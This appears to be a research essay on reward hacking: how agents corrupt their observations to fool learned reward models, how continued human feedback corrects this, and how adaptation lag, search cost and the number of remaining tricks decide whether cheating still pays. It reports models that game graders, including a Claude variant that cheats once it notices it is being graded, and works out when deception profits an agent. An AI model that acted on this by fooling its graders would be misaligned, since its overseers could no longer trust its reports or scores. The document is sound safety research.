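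These results count against the view that trained models never act on beliefs about reward. But the evidence that this tendency grows during training comes only from the o3 run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some further end, such as avoiding modification. It did not test whether a model would corrupt what the grader sees, since a model that switches to double quotation marks still gives the grader accurate information about its code. Under Turner's stricter standard, a reward optimiser must reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. His published prediction also requires the system to interfere with the reward signal itself.

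The tendency may also depend on whether the model notices that it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but on tasks without grading it was no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on those tasks too by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. A model like this might behave honestly in conversation but still try to maximize its score whenever it notices one.

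### Which habits training spreads

The rise over o3's training fits a simple account of selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe reinforcement learning with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, training gives each possible answer a weight w, and the share z̄ of answers that have some trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

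Here z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, w̄ is the average weight, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to get higher weights. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the others. If training keeps only the successes, the covariance is 0.06 − 0.051 = 0.009 and the average weight is 0.51, so the share of answers with the trait rises by 0.018, to 11.8%. If the success rates stay the same, these answers are in the majority after 13 rounds. The trait spreads as long as answers with it succeed more often, even if it doesn't cause the success. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked the traits of language models during training.

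*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a related framework for measuring the separate training pressures behind such changes. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

A rough calculation shows how training in more environments can favor reasoning about the grader, which helps in all of them, over habits that each help in only one. Suppose each habit starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and each round of training multiplies the weight of any strategy it reinforces by 1.1. If 100 rounds are split evenly between two environments, each habit is reinforced 50 times and reasoning about the grader 100 times. Reasoning about the grader then grows relative to each habit by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, which is less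 than the 1,000 it needs to catch up. With ten environments, each habit is reinforced only 10 times, so the factor is 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, and reasoning about the grader overtakes every habit. *Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a toy model, likewise found that enough diversity can make up for a low starting probability.

Turner mentioned this possibility in 2022, but added that broad training just as strongly favours any other motive that serves all the tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is less guarded and holds that present training methods produce models that want high scores.

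### Models that grade their own answers

A model that supplies its own reward could maximize it by always giving itself top marks. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gave Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, control of its own reward in what he calls a toy project. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, then graded each answer from 0 to 9 by any standard it chose, and that grade became the answer's reward. The model already graded generously before training. When it named a single number, that number was 9 in 42 of 71 cases.

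Inflated grades bring no advantage in this set-up unless they are uneven. The training method, GRPO, compares 16 answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 get a 9, there is nothing to reinforce. The grading reply itself earns reward only for containing a valid number, so training favours answers that draw higher grades than the rest of their group, not generous grading as such.

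Zhong ran the experiment 60 times, with very different results. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and one produced hyphenated word salad. Another learned to call its answer a complete and well-structured draft worth "a full Band 10/10". That model exploited a grader that treats praise inside an answer as a sign of quality, but it altered only the answer, which the grader was supposed to read.

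## How does human feedback reduce the reward for fooling the reward model?

If the reward model keeps being trained on a person's reports of how good the world really is, a corrupted observation that earns the maximum reward now may earn nothing after the next round of training. Everitt and Hutter's remedy depends on this. Ring and Orseau's model had no person giving feedback, so the same observations always earned reward.

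### How the correction works

Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that has gained extensive control over its observations but none over the feedback data. The thermostat with the lamp fits this description if the people in the room can report whether they are warm. The argument then has four steps:

1. The thermostat switches on the lamp. The thermometer reads 70 although the room is at 50, and the reward model gives the maximum reward because it learned from readings taken in warm rooms.
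2. The occupants are cold and report it. Their report reaches the reward model as feedback data, which the lamp does not affect.
3. Training on the report lowers the reward that the model gives for using the lamp.
4. To earn a high reward again, the thermostat must either heat the room or find another way to fool the model, such as blowing a little warm air straight at the sensor.

If the thermostat finds a new way to fool the reward model, the cycle starts again. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the human greatly reduces the incentive to corrupt observations but does not remove it. How much the incentive falls depends on how quickly the reward model adapts and how easily the agent finds new corruptions. They argue this in words, and although their appendix proves theorems about related problems, none measures this reduction. Even so, every agent design they recommend includes a human in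 the loop.

The correction only removes a reward, so the agent still has to discover that honest work earns one. A policy that has learned to use the lamp may rarely try the heater. Christiano and colleagues had to account for a milder version of this problem. One of their learning algorithms limits how much each update can change the policy, so the agent may explore too little when the reward model changes. They therefore adjusted the algorithm's bonus for varied actions.

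Experiments support the claim that continuing to retrain the reward model matters. Christiano and colleagues compared their usual method with a version that gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, the second version sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result by Borja Ibarz and co-workers, who froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's reward rose while its game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues argue that feedback during training lets the user spot and correct such exploits.

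However, these agents had accurate observations and exploited flawed scores. In the Pong comparison, the "human" was a program that read the true game score, so nothing shown on the screen could have fooled it. The experiments therefore support the third step of the argument but do not test the second.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four conditions. Everitt and Hutter discuss some of them openly, while others are implicit in their scenario:

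- The human sees the true state of the world.
- The feedback arrives intact.
- The agent gains nothing by overwriting the reward model or its output.
- The reward model can tell a corrupted history from an honest one.

The occupants of the cold room meet the first condition because they feel the temperature directly. If they relied on the thermometer, they would approve of the lamp. In Everitt and Hutter's causal diagram, the human has a separate observation of the world, but a real system may not give the human one.

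The human must also have a chance to judge the corrupted behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. If all the models give a corrupted clip a high reward, this method may never select it for comparison.

Everitt and Hutter admit that assuming the feedback stays intact may seem contrived, since an agent that can corrupt its observations could presumably corrupt the feedback just as easily. They reply that the agent may have no reason to corrupt the feedback if its designers choose its objective with that danger in mind. They use human feedback to defend only against corrupted observations, and this defence fails once the agent controls the feedback.

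The condition about overwriting rules out agents that maximise the reward signal itself. Everitt and Hutter prove that any history with the maximum signal at every step is optimal for such an agent, whatever combination of corruptions produced it. The occupants could train the reward model to give 0 for tampering, but an agent that writes its own reward signal would never receive the 0. Current-reward optimisation prevents this, so once feedback has taught the model to give less reward for using the lamp, every plan that uses it scores lower.

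### When a fake looks exactly like success

The remaining condition, that the reward model can detect the corruption, depends on the information it receives. Everitt and Hutter call a reward function corruption indifferent if it ignores the agent's actions. They note that such a function has only a limited ability to infer whether an observation is genuine.

Human feedback can reduce this reward somewhat because many fakes leave traces. On the diamond board, a view with four diamonds is suspicious because the board holds only one. A reward model that had learned this could give such a view no reward. The agent could instead add a single fake diamond, which can look exactly like success, but it would then earn only 1 per step, as it would for the real one. It would also need more than the two moves that the honest plan takes. Since a perfect forgery earns no more per step than the success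 it imitates, the agent has reason to prefer it only if it is quicker or easier to produce. The lamp is quicker than the heater because it raises the reading at once, while the heater needs three steps.

Suppose the thermostat's reward model takes only the current reading as input. A person compares two clips, one from a heated room and one from a cold room with the lamp on, and prefers the heated room. The thermometer reads 70 throughout both. The model has a single score for a reading of 70, so it gives the clips equal totals and predicts a 50% chance of either choice, whatever that score is. Training pushes this score up for one clip and down for the other, so the changes cancel and the comparison leaves the model unchanged.

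The person can still lower that score by comparing clips that read 70 with clips from an honestly cold room that read 50. As an illustration, suppose that people always prefer a heated room to a cold one, and always prefer a cold room without the lamp to a cold room with it. If a share q of the clips that read 70 come from the lamp, people will choose the 70 clip with frequency 1 − q. The model that fits these choices best gives the two kinds of clip totals that differ by

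R(70) − R(50) = ln((1 − q)/q).

The difference is zero when half of the clips are fakes and negative when more than half are. At 80% it is about −1.4, so the model gives more reward for a reading of 50 than for a reading of 70. This removes the thermostat's incentive to use the lamp, but also its incentive to heat the room.

To tell the two cases apart, the reward model needs a record of what the agent did. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues takes the current observation and action as input, or the last four observations in Atari games. The current action would help when the thermostat switches on the lamp. At later steps the thermostat does nothing and the thermometer reads 70, as they would in a warm room where the heater has just gone off, so a short clip of these steps contains no trace of the lamp. Christiano and colleagues mention the general solution, a reward model that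 takes the whole sequence as input and carries information forward from one step to the next.

In principle, a reward function can avoid the problem on many tasks if it takes the whole history of actions and observations as input. Everitt and colleagues show that this is possible when some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably does the task. The function checks whether the agent has followed that rule so far and gives reward only if it has. On the diamond board, it rewards an agent that moves one step up and one step right and then stops. Leike and colleagues give a similar proof, in which the function rewards only histories on a list of acceptable ones.

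Neither construction is practical. Everitt and colleagues point out that anyone who could write down the right sequence of actions could program the agent to follow it. A useful reward model has to recognise a completed task however the agent completed it, including in ways nobody had considered. Leike and colleagues add that the model must be able to represent such a reward function, learn it from a feasible amount of feedback and generalise correctly to new cases.

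A full record may also not be enough. If a visitor leaves a lamp beside the sensor, the thermostat's actions and readings may exactly match those from a warm room, so no function of that record can tell the two rooms apart. Everitt and colleagues therefore note that in random or unfamiliar environments, the observations usually have to reveal something about the task itself.

### One comparison, worked through

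When the conditions hold, a simple example shows how the correction works. It uses the Bradley–Terry model (1952), the method of fitting the reward model to comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives a clip with the lamp a total reward of 1.0 and a clip with the heater a total of 0.5, but a person prefers the clip with the heater. Suppose also that training can change each total without affecting anything else.

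Before training, the model's probability for the person's choice is

P = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1.0) ≈ 0.38.

Training tries to make −ln P as small as possible. Following the slope of this quantity, each label changes the totals by

- honest clip: +η(1 − P)
- corrupted clip: −η(1 − P)

where η is the step size. The less probable the person's choice was under the model, the larger the change.

With a step size of 0.5, each total moves by 0.5 × 0.62, or about 0.31. The honest clip rises to 0.81 and the corrupted clip falls to 0.69, so one label reverses their order. With a step size of 0.05, the first label only narrows the gap from 0.50 to 0.44. Each further label narrows it by slightly less than the one before, because the person's choice becomes more probable under the model as the gap shrinks. After eight labels the corrupted clip's total is still higher by 0.04, and after the ninth the honest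 clip's total is higher.

Until then, the model keeps giving the lamp a higher reward. A small step size does, however, limit how much a few false labels can mislead the model. Everitt and Hutter considered slower learning as a protection against corrupted feedback for this reason, but noted that it would make the human less able to protect against corrupted observations.

Real reward models differ from this example. Christiano and colleagues stored every comparison in a database and fitted their model to all of them, so training could use the same label many times. In the example, nine passes over one label would have the same effect as nine separate labels. But such a database would also contain the older comparisons that taught the model to reward a reading of 70, and these can move the scores back toward their earlier values.

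A neural network also cannot change its scores for two clips without changing its scores for others, because all the scores depend on shared parameters. One complaint about the lamp might lower the reward for every trick that warms the sensor, which would help. But it might equally lower the reward for every clip in which the heater is off, including clips from rooms that are already warm.

Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance for random answers can also slow the correction, because it keeps the model from giving either choice a probability below 5%. A label that contradicts a very confident model is then treated largely as a mistake, so it changes the scores less. In the example above, the allowance reduces the factor 1 − P only from 0.62 to 0.54. If the corrupted clip were ahead by 5 points instead of 0.5, the factor would drop from 0.99 to 0.11, and the label would move the scores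 only about a ninth as far as it would without the allowance. If the model rates a corruption far above honest work, fixing that may therefore take many labels, even if all of them are correct.

### Does the prospect of correction deter the agent?

So far, the agent has benefited from the corruption before the correction arrives. The prospect of correction may also deter it, depending on which version of the reward model it uses to judge its plans. Everitt and Hutter define three options. In one, the agent judges plans by the feedback it would have received under some default policy, which is mainly useful as a defence against corrupted feedback. With the other two, the stationary and dynamic reward functions, the agent treats expected corrections in opposite ways.

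R(h | D) is the reward that the model gives a history h after training on feedback data D. At step t, the agent has received the data Dₜ. It considers a plan that leads to the history hₖ at a later step k, when it expects the data to have grown to Dₖ.

- The stationary reward function is R(hₖ | Dₜ).
- The dynamic reward function is R(hₖ | Dₖ).

The stationary function evaluates plans using the reward model as trained so far, without future feedback. The dynamic function evaluates them using the reward model as it will be after the feedback the agent expects. Both are compatible with current-reward optimisation. In the dynamic case, the agent applies the present training procedure to imagined feedback, so it still gains nothing by planning to overwrite the model.

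The thermostat illustrates the difference. As before, it plans ten steps ahead, and the heater needs three steps to warm the room. Suppose also that the thermostat can power only one device at a time, that switching devices takes a step, and that after four steps of lamp use the occupants' complaints reduce the lamp's reward from 1 to 0.

| Plan | Total by the stationary function | Total by the dynamic function |
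|---|---|---|
| Heater from the start | 7 | 7 |
| Lamp throughout | 10 | 4 |
| Lamp for four steps, then heater | 6 | 6 |

The stationary agent chooses the lamp because it expects a reward of 10. After four steps the reward model changes, and the agent replans and switches to the heater. It earns 6 in total, less than if it had heated the room from the start. The dynamic agent predicts the complaints and never uses the lamp, so the occupants have a warm room for seven steps instead of two.

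The complaints deter the agent here because they take effect early. If they took eight steps to have any effect, using the lamp would earn the agent a reward of 8, and the dynamic agent would use it too.

Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that has worked out that people object to stealing, although its reward model has not yet learned this. With a stationary reward function, the agent is likely to start a plan that involves stealing and stop only when people notice and correct the reward model. With a dynamic reward function, it may never start, because it can predict from what it knows about people that their feedback would force it to abandon the plan.

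This knowledge has to include what people will notice. If the agent expects the theft to stay secret, it imagines feedback with no complaint, and the dynamic function gives it no reason not to steal. The deterrent is therefore weakest against corruptions that the agent believes the human cannot detect.

A stationary agent can also change its plans whenever the reward model changes, and Everitt and Hutter compare it to a person who keeps making dental appointments and cancelling them at the last moment. The agent has no reason to seek information about what people want either, because it ignores future learning when it values a plan. The dynamic function removes both weaknesses, but it can give the agent a motive to corrupt the feedback that will shape its reward.

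Feedback can also deter a stationary agent. Leike and colleagues observe that feedback on an agent's behaviour concerns only what has already happened. To prevent a bad outcome, the user has to tell the reward model about it beforehand. If the occupants say they would object to a lamp beside the sensor, Dₜ already contains the objection, and the reward model gives the lamp a low score before the thermostat has ever used it. To apply this knowledge to an action it has never taken, the agent must be able to plan.

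Such feedback is hard to provide because the user has to think of the corruption before the agent tries it. Leike and colleagues suggest that a learned model of the environment could generate videos of hypothetical situations for people to judge. They warn that the videos might leave out important details or be impossible to understand, and consider it more practical to describe bad outcomes in ordinary language.

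### What ordinary training resembles

Model-free agents do not simulate future histories, so they do not explicitly use either function. Everitt and Hutter say that these agents' objective most resembles the dynamic one. At each step, the agent's reward comes from the reward model as trained up to that step, so its total includes the low rewards that follow a correction. Everitt and colleagues likewise describe the standard reinforcement learning objective as a sum in which each future reward comes from the reward function in use at the time.

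The resemblance is in how the rewards add up, and it does not give the agent foresight. An agent that learns by trial and error has to experience a correction before it can affect the agent's behaviour. If the reward model retains what it has learned, the human needs to correct each corruption only once. A thermostat that has lost its reward for using the lamp will be less likely to blow warm air at the sensor only if it generalises from the lamp to tricks of every kind.

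The timing of retraining also matters. Suppose the thermostat learns from separate ten-step episodes and retraining always happens between them. A single version of the reward model then supplies every reward in an episode, so the later fall in reward never counts against the decision to switch on the lamp. In practice, this agent would behave like a stationary one and exploit each error until the reward model was next updated. Christiano and colleagues, who retrained the reward model while the agent learned, chose learning algorithms that are robust to a changing reward function. Such robustness helps an agent adjust after a correction but does not make it expect one.

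Model-free algorithms also differ in how they treat changes in their own future behaviour, so they may respond differently to the prospect of correction. Two of the best known, SARSA and Q-learning, estimate the value of an action as its reward plus the value of what comes next. For the second part, SARSA uses the next action the agent actually takes, while Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value. If a correction will change what the agent does later, SARSA's estimates can reflect this, but Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will go on to act as its present estimates recommend. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA naturally take account of such changes and that Q-learning may ignore them.

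*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction for systems whose users change their minds. One objective judges each step by the user's preferences at that step, and another judges every step by the user's initial preferences. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are close to the first, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it is, on one interpretation, close to the second. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a user who at first approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

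In the basic recipe for language models that Lambert describes, no further feedback arrives once optimisation begins, so Dₖ equals Dₜ and the stationary and dynamic functions are identical. An agent that looked ahead would expect no correction, and any corruption that fooled the finished reward model would keep its full reward.

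## How quickly must the reward model adapt?

A human in the loop limits how long an agent can gain reward from a corruption. This limit, the adaptation lag, is the number of steps between the first use of the corruption and the moment the reward model stops rewarding it. Everitt and Hutter gave no formula for how the incentive depends on this lag, so the following calculation is an illustration and does not come from their paper.

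### A break-even calculation

Suppose that honest work earns H per step. A corruption earns C per step for a lag of L steps, after which it earns nothing and the agent needs S steps to find another. If the agent earns nothing while it searches, each cycle lasts L + S steps and brings in LC. Corruption then beats honest work when

LC / (L + S) > H, which rearranges to S/L < C/H − 1.

Suppose a thermostat controls a building where people keep opening the doors. The heater can hold the right temperature only 60% of the time, so H = 0.6, while a trick like the lamp earns C = 1. The right-hand side is then 2/3, so a search is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 20 steps when the lag is 30 steps, or fewer than 2 when the lag is 3.

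Increasing the reward for honest work has a similar effect. If draught-proofing raised H to 0.9, the longest worthwhile search at a lag of 30 steps would drop from 20 steps to about 3. Without draught-proofing, the lag would have to fall to 5 steps to produce the same reduction.

The agent may not have to stop working in order to search, however. A thermostat could plan its next trick while the heater runs. If it earns H during the search, each cycle brings in LC + SH, and the gain over honest work is

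L(C − H) / (L + S) per step.

This is positive whenever C is greater than H, so corruption always pays and feedback only shrinks the gain.

| Lag (steps) | Longest worthwhile search if searching earns nothing | Gain per step if a 20-step search costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 steps | 0.24 |
| 10 | 6.7 steps | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2 steps | 0.05 |

Most cases probably lie between these two. If the agent earns E per step while searching, corruption increases its total reward when S/L is below (C − H)/(H − E). With E = 0.3 and a lag of 30, corruption is worthwhile for searches of up to 40 steps, and this limit grows without bound as E approaches H. Fast correction can therefore remove the incentive only if the agent loses reward while searching. A model-based agent that finds its tricks by simulating them may lose very little.

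The calculation applies to agents that foresee corrections, and to agents that learn from the reward they receive over a period long enough to include a correction. It does not apply to a planner with a stationary reward function. Such a planner expects each corruption to earn C indefinitely, so it uses any corruption for which C is greater than H, whatever the lag. A short lag still limits how long the planner leaves the room cold.

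### Where the time goes

Four delays separate the first use of a corruption from the return to honest work, and the occupants of the cold room suffer through all of them. Someone has to see the corrupted behaviour, someone has to label it, and the reward model has to train on the label. These three delays make up the lag. The policy then has to unlearn the corrupted behaviour. It earns little while it does so, which means that for the agent this fourth delay works like a longer search.

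*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes the training procedure in enough detail to estimate these delays. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games for 50 million steps each, in 500 iterations of 100,000 steps. The reward model stayed fixed during each iteration. Between iterations it trained on 6,250 batches of labelled pairs of clips, each clip lasting 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. A program with access to the true game score labelled the pairs in most runs, and people labelled them in a few.

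Labellers can take a long time to see the corruption, because they see so little of what the agent does. The fullest schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 collected before training and the rest at a rate that fell from roughly 50 pairs of clips per iteration to 5. If a trick appears in 1% of clips, a random sample of 50 pairs early in training will probably include it within an iteration or two. Late in training, a sample of 5 pairs has only about a 10% chance of including it, so the trick will go unseen for ten iterations on average, or a million steps. Ibarz and colleagues also tried schedules with 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, which would lengthen the wait roughly in proportion.

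A better choice of comparisons can shorten this delay. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives a simple example in which the agent has n options and the reward function overrates one of them. A random pair includes that option with probability 2/n, so random comparisons take n/2 tries on average to expose the error, or 50 tries with 100 options. But the agent now chooses the overrated option, so comparing its current choice with some fixed alternative exposes the error in one comparison.

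The contractors employed by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, but waiting for a labeller takes much longer. In the runs with human feedback, the annotators working for Ibarz and colleagues labelled clips about every six hours. By then the agent had completed about 12 iterations, or 1.2 million steps, which is some 22 hours of play at the speed of the clips. If faster computers let the agent run twice as fast but people label no faster, the lag measured in steps doubles, while the length of a 20-step search does not change.

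The third delay depends on how often the reward model trains on a new label and how much each pass changes the model. In their Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues trained the model continuously, typically on one label for every ten steps the agent took. They used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight once the total grew large. At that rate, the model trained on each label about once every 30,000 steps. Larger changes per pass would shorten the delay but also give a false label more influence.

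A trained policy may take as long to unlearn a trick as it took to learn it. Suppose the trick appears in 1% of a policy's episodes, and each training update multiplies the odds of it appearing by 1.1 while the reward model favours it. If the reward model is corrected after 5 updates, the share of episodes with the trick has risen to only 1.6%. After 50 updates it has risen to 54%, and getting back to 1% takes another 50 updates if each one divides the odds by 1.1.

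How quickly an agent responds to a correction also depends on its learning algorithm. The agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues kept up to a million steps of past experience and recalculated the rewards with the current reward model every time they learned from it. A correction therefore changed the reward for every remembered use of a trick, so the agent could learn that the trick was no longer rewarded without trying it again. An agent that discards its old experience has to repeat the trick to learn this.

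### What happens when feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues tested whether adaptation matters by gathering all their labels at the start of training, which stopped the reward model from adapting and produced the endless volleys in Pong. They compared this with gathering labels throughout training, using 700 labels per run on simulated robots and about 5,500 on Atari games. Both versions had about the same number of labels, so the difference came from when the labels arrived. They explained that an improving agent keeps reaching situations that the early labels did not cover. The reward model then captures only part of the goal, and maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour.

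Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models had a better chance, because each came from the most successful run on its game and had learned from the full set of labels. Even so, a new agent trained on the frozen model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse because it learned to exploit the model's flaws.

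Exploitation still occurred with continued feedback, but it did not last. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score fall for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained many mistakes. One would expect a temporary dip like this when a correction arrives late. They found persistent exploitation only when feedback was frozen, and concluded that online feedback effectively prevented it in Atari games.

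These experiments compare updates every 100,000 steps with no updates, so they do not measure how infrequent updates could be before exploitation persists.

### Repairing a reward in rounds

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closer to the delusion box, because one of their test environments is a version of the tomato garden in which a sprinkler tile makes the tomatoes look watered. A designer's hand-written reward counts tomatoes that look watered, so an agent trained on it walks to the sprinkler and stays there. Their method keeps this reward and adds a learned correction:

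new reward = hand-written reward + correction.

Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from this policy and from a reference policy, which in the garden waters only a few of the tomatoes.
3. Compare each of the first policy's episodes with each of the reference policy's.
4. Refit the correction to all the comparisons gathered so far.

In the fourth step, two extra terms limit the correction. One keeps it close to zero on pairs that the hand-written reward already ranked correctly. The other applies to pairs that the hand-written reward ranked wrongly, and favours lowering the reward of the worse episode over raising that of the better one. The method therefore tends to lower the reward for the sprinkler without raising it for the reference policy's incomplete watering.

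Each round in the garden used 19 episodes from each policy, making 361 comparisons. After two rounds, the method did substantially better than every alternative tested. The same was true in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, with 6,241 comparisons per round, and insulin dosing, with 1,521. In a traffic simulation, it only matched the best alternative. It eventually outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

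More rounds did not help one alternative method, which also learned a correction but compared only episodes from the agent's own policy. In the garden, the agent headed for the sprinkler in all of these episodes, and those in which it passed more tomatoes on the way won their comparisons. The correction raised the reward for the tiles along that route, so the agent kept to it and never explored the other half of the garden.

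Another alternative learned the whole reward from comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and its performance rose and fell from round to round. After 1,800 comparisons, it rewarded every step onto a tomato tile, although only the first visit waters the plant, so the agent stayed on a single tomato. The break-even calculation assumes that a correction ends a corruption, but here a new round of labels could also make the behaviour worse.

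A program with access to the true reward produced all the labels, with some random errors, so nothing the sprinkler did could corrupt them. The results therefore show how quickly retraining can work when the feedback is sound. Performance in the garden suffered when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise in the labels. With twice the noise, a comparison that the program would have labelled correctly 90% of the time is labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

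Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that performance deteriorated when they trained new policies on the repaired insulin reward for much longer than the repair rounds had lasted. Longer training on the repaired pandemic reward improved performance. In at least some tasks, then, a correction may hold only for about as much optimisation as the repair rounds involved, and feedback has to continue for as long as training does.

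### Retraining reward models for language models

Developers of language models often repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and optimising against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the effects of four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. A much larger reward model, standing in for human labellers, chose the better answer in each pair. A small reward model learned from these choices, and the language model then trained against it for 6,000 steps.

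In the first round, the large model's score for the language model fell below zero once training had moved the language model far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance. Most versions of the method improved less after the third round, and all of them still showed a small amount of exploitation after the fourth.

Keeping the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest ones. This was mainly because there were more labels, since a sample drawn from all the rounds but only as large as a single round did not do as well as the full set. Christiano and colleagues had discarded old labels so that the reward model would adapt faster, but in this experiment discarding them made it easier to exploit.

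Wolf and colleagues also found that the policy may never recover, even with a better reward model. When they kept training the same policy from round to round, it exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average score from the large model did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimisation had left its answers with too little variety for it to find better ones. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice, though it also discards whatever the policy had learned without exploiting the reward model.

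Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, cut the delay to a single training step. Their tasks were mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, a rule-based checker picks a correct solution from the policy's attempts, and another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then trains to score the original above the rewritten version. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions the checker accepted were correct, but it missed more than a third of all the correct ones.

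Policies trained this way did better on several mathematics benchmarks than policies trained with a fixed reward model or with rule-based rewards alone, but the improvement was small. Average accuracy rose by 0.54% for one small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Training pairs arrived at every step, so nobody had to notice an exploit first. But the method needs a checker that the policy cannot easily fool, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming have one.

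Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, worked on two tasks without such a checker, counselling patients and writing short stories. They left the reward model as it was and subtracted penalties from its score:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, looks for recurring faults that the reward model seems to score highly, and can add one penalty to a list. A second language model checks every answer against the list. A new penalty takes effect with the next batch of answers, without retraining. The researchers measured the true quality of the answers with separate benchmarks.

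| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and made the decline smaller, but did not stop it completely. The lag is visible in one habit, opening counselling replies with "Okay". With the reward model alone, the share of replies that opened this way grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it grew in the same way until a penalty covered the habit and the policy began to lose reward for it.

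Frequent checks catch a habit quickly only once it has spread, because the method accepts a new penalty only if the habit appears in answers to at least two of the 16 prompts in the sample. Assuming the analysing model never misses it, a habit found in 10% of all answers meets this condition in about 84% of samples. A habit found in 1% of answers meets it in only about 4% of samples, so it would survive for about 125 of the 200 training steps on average.

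None of these language models could weigh a future correction against a present gain, because training scored each answer with the reward in use at the time. In this kind of training, correcting the reward quickly keeps bad behavior from spreading but does not make the policy less likely to try it in the first place.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that updating the evaluator alongside the policy helps with outdated supervision, but warns that the two can settle into a new form of exploitation that is harder to detect. Baldo and colleagues also tested a single large correction. They added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the known bad habits to the roughly 30,000 original ones, retrained the reward model, and trained a new counselling policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits that appeared were new.

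## Can the agent keep finding new ways to fool a corrected reward model?

After a correction, the agent can search for another way to corrupt its observations. The break-even calculation used a fixed length for this search, but the actual length depends on how many corruptions still work. A single correction may remove one of them or many.

### How many tricks are left?

Suppose the thermostat in the draughty building can try 1,000 tricks, 100 of which fool the reward model at the start. It tries one at random at each step, so it needs ten steps on average to find one that works. With the rewards used earlier and a lag of 30 steps, searching earns more than running the heater only if it takes fewer than 20 steps. Feedback therefore only has to reduce the number of working tricks to 50, because searching then takes 20 steps on average and earns no more than running the heater.

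| What each correction removes | Corrections until searching stops paying | Steps spent on corruption |
|---|---|---|
| One trick | 50 | 1,500 |
| A family of ten tricks | 5 | 150 |
| Every trick that heats the sensor directly (at least 50) | 1 | 30 |
| One trick, but a new one becomes available each time | No number is enough | No limit |

In the first row, the agent has a finite number of tricks, and corrections slowly use them up. In the third row, one label removes a whole family of tricks. The supply in the last row is open-ended, meaning that new tricks turn up as fast as people can correct the old ones, even if the total number is finite.

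A thermostat that can simulate tricks while the heater runs loses no reward by searching for them, so it will keep cheating until none are left. That takes 100 corrections and 3,000 steps if each correction removes one trick.

### What one label teaches

A complaint about the lamp marks one record of actions and readings as bad, but it doesn't give the reason. The reward model could fit the complaint equally well either by giving a low reward whenever the lamp is on or by giving one whenever the reading rises faster than the heater could raise it. Only the second rule also covers blowing warm air at the sensor, so a model that learned the first would need another complaint to correct that trick.

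Broad rules also have drawbacks. Strong sunshine may warm the room quickly, and the rule about speed would then wrongly withhold the reward. The rule also misses a perfect forgery, such as a dim lamp that warms the sensor exactly as slowly as the heater warms the room.

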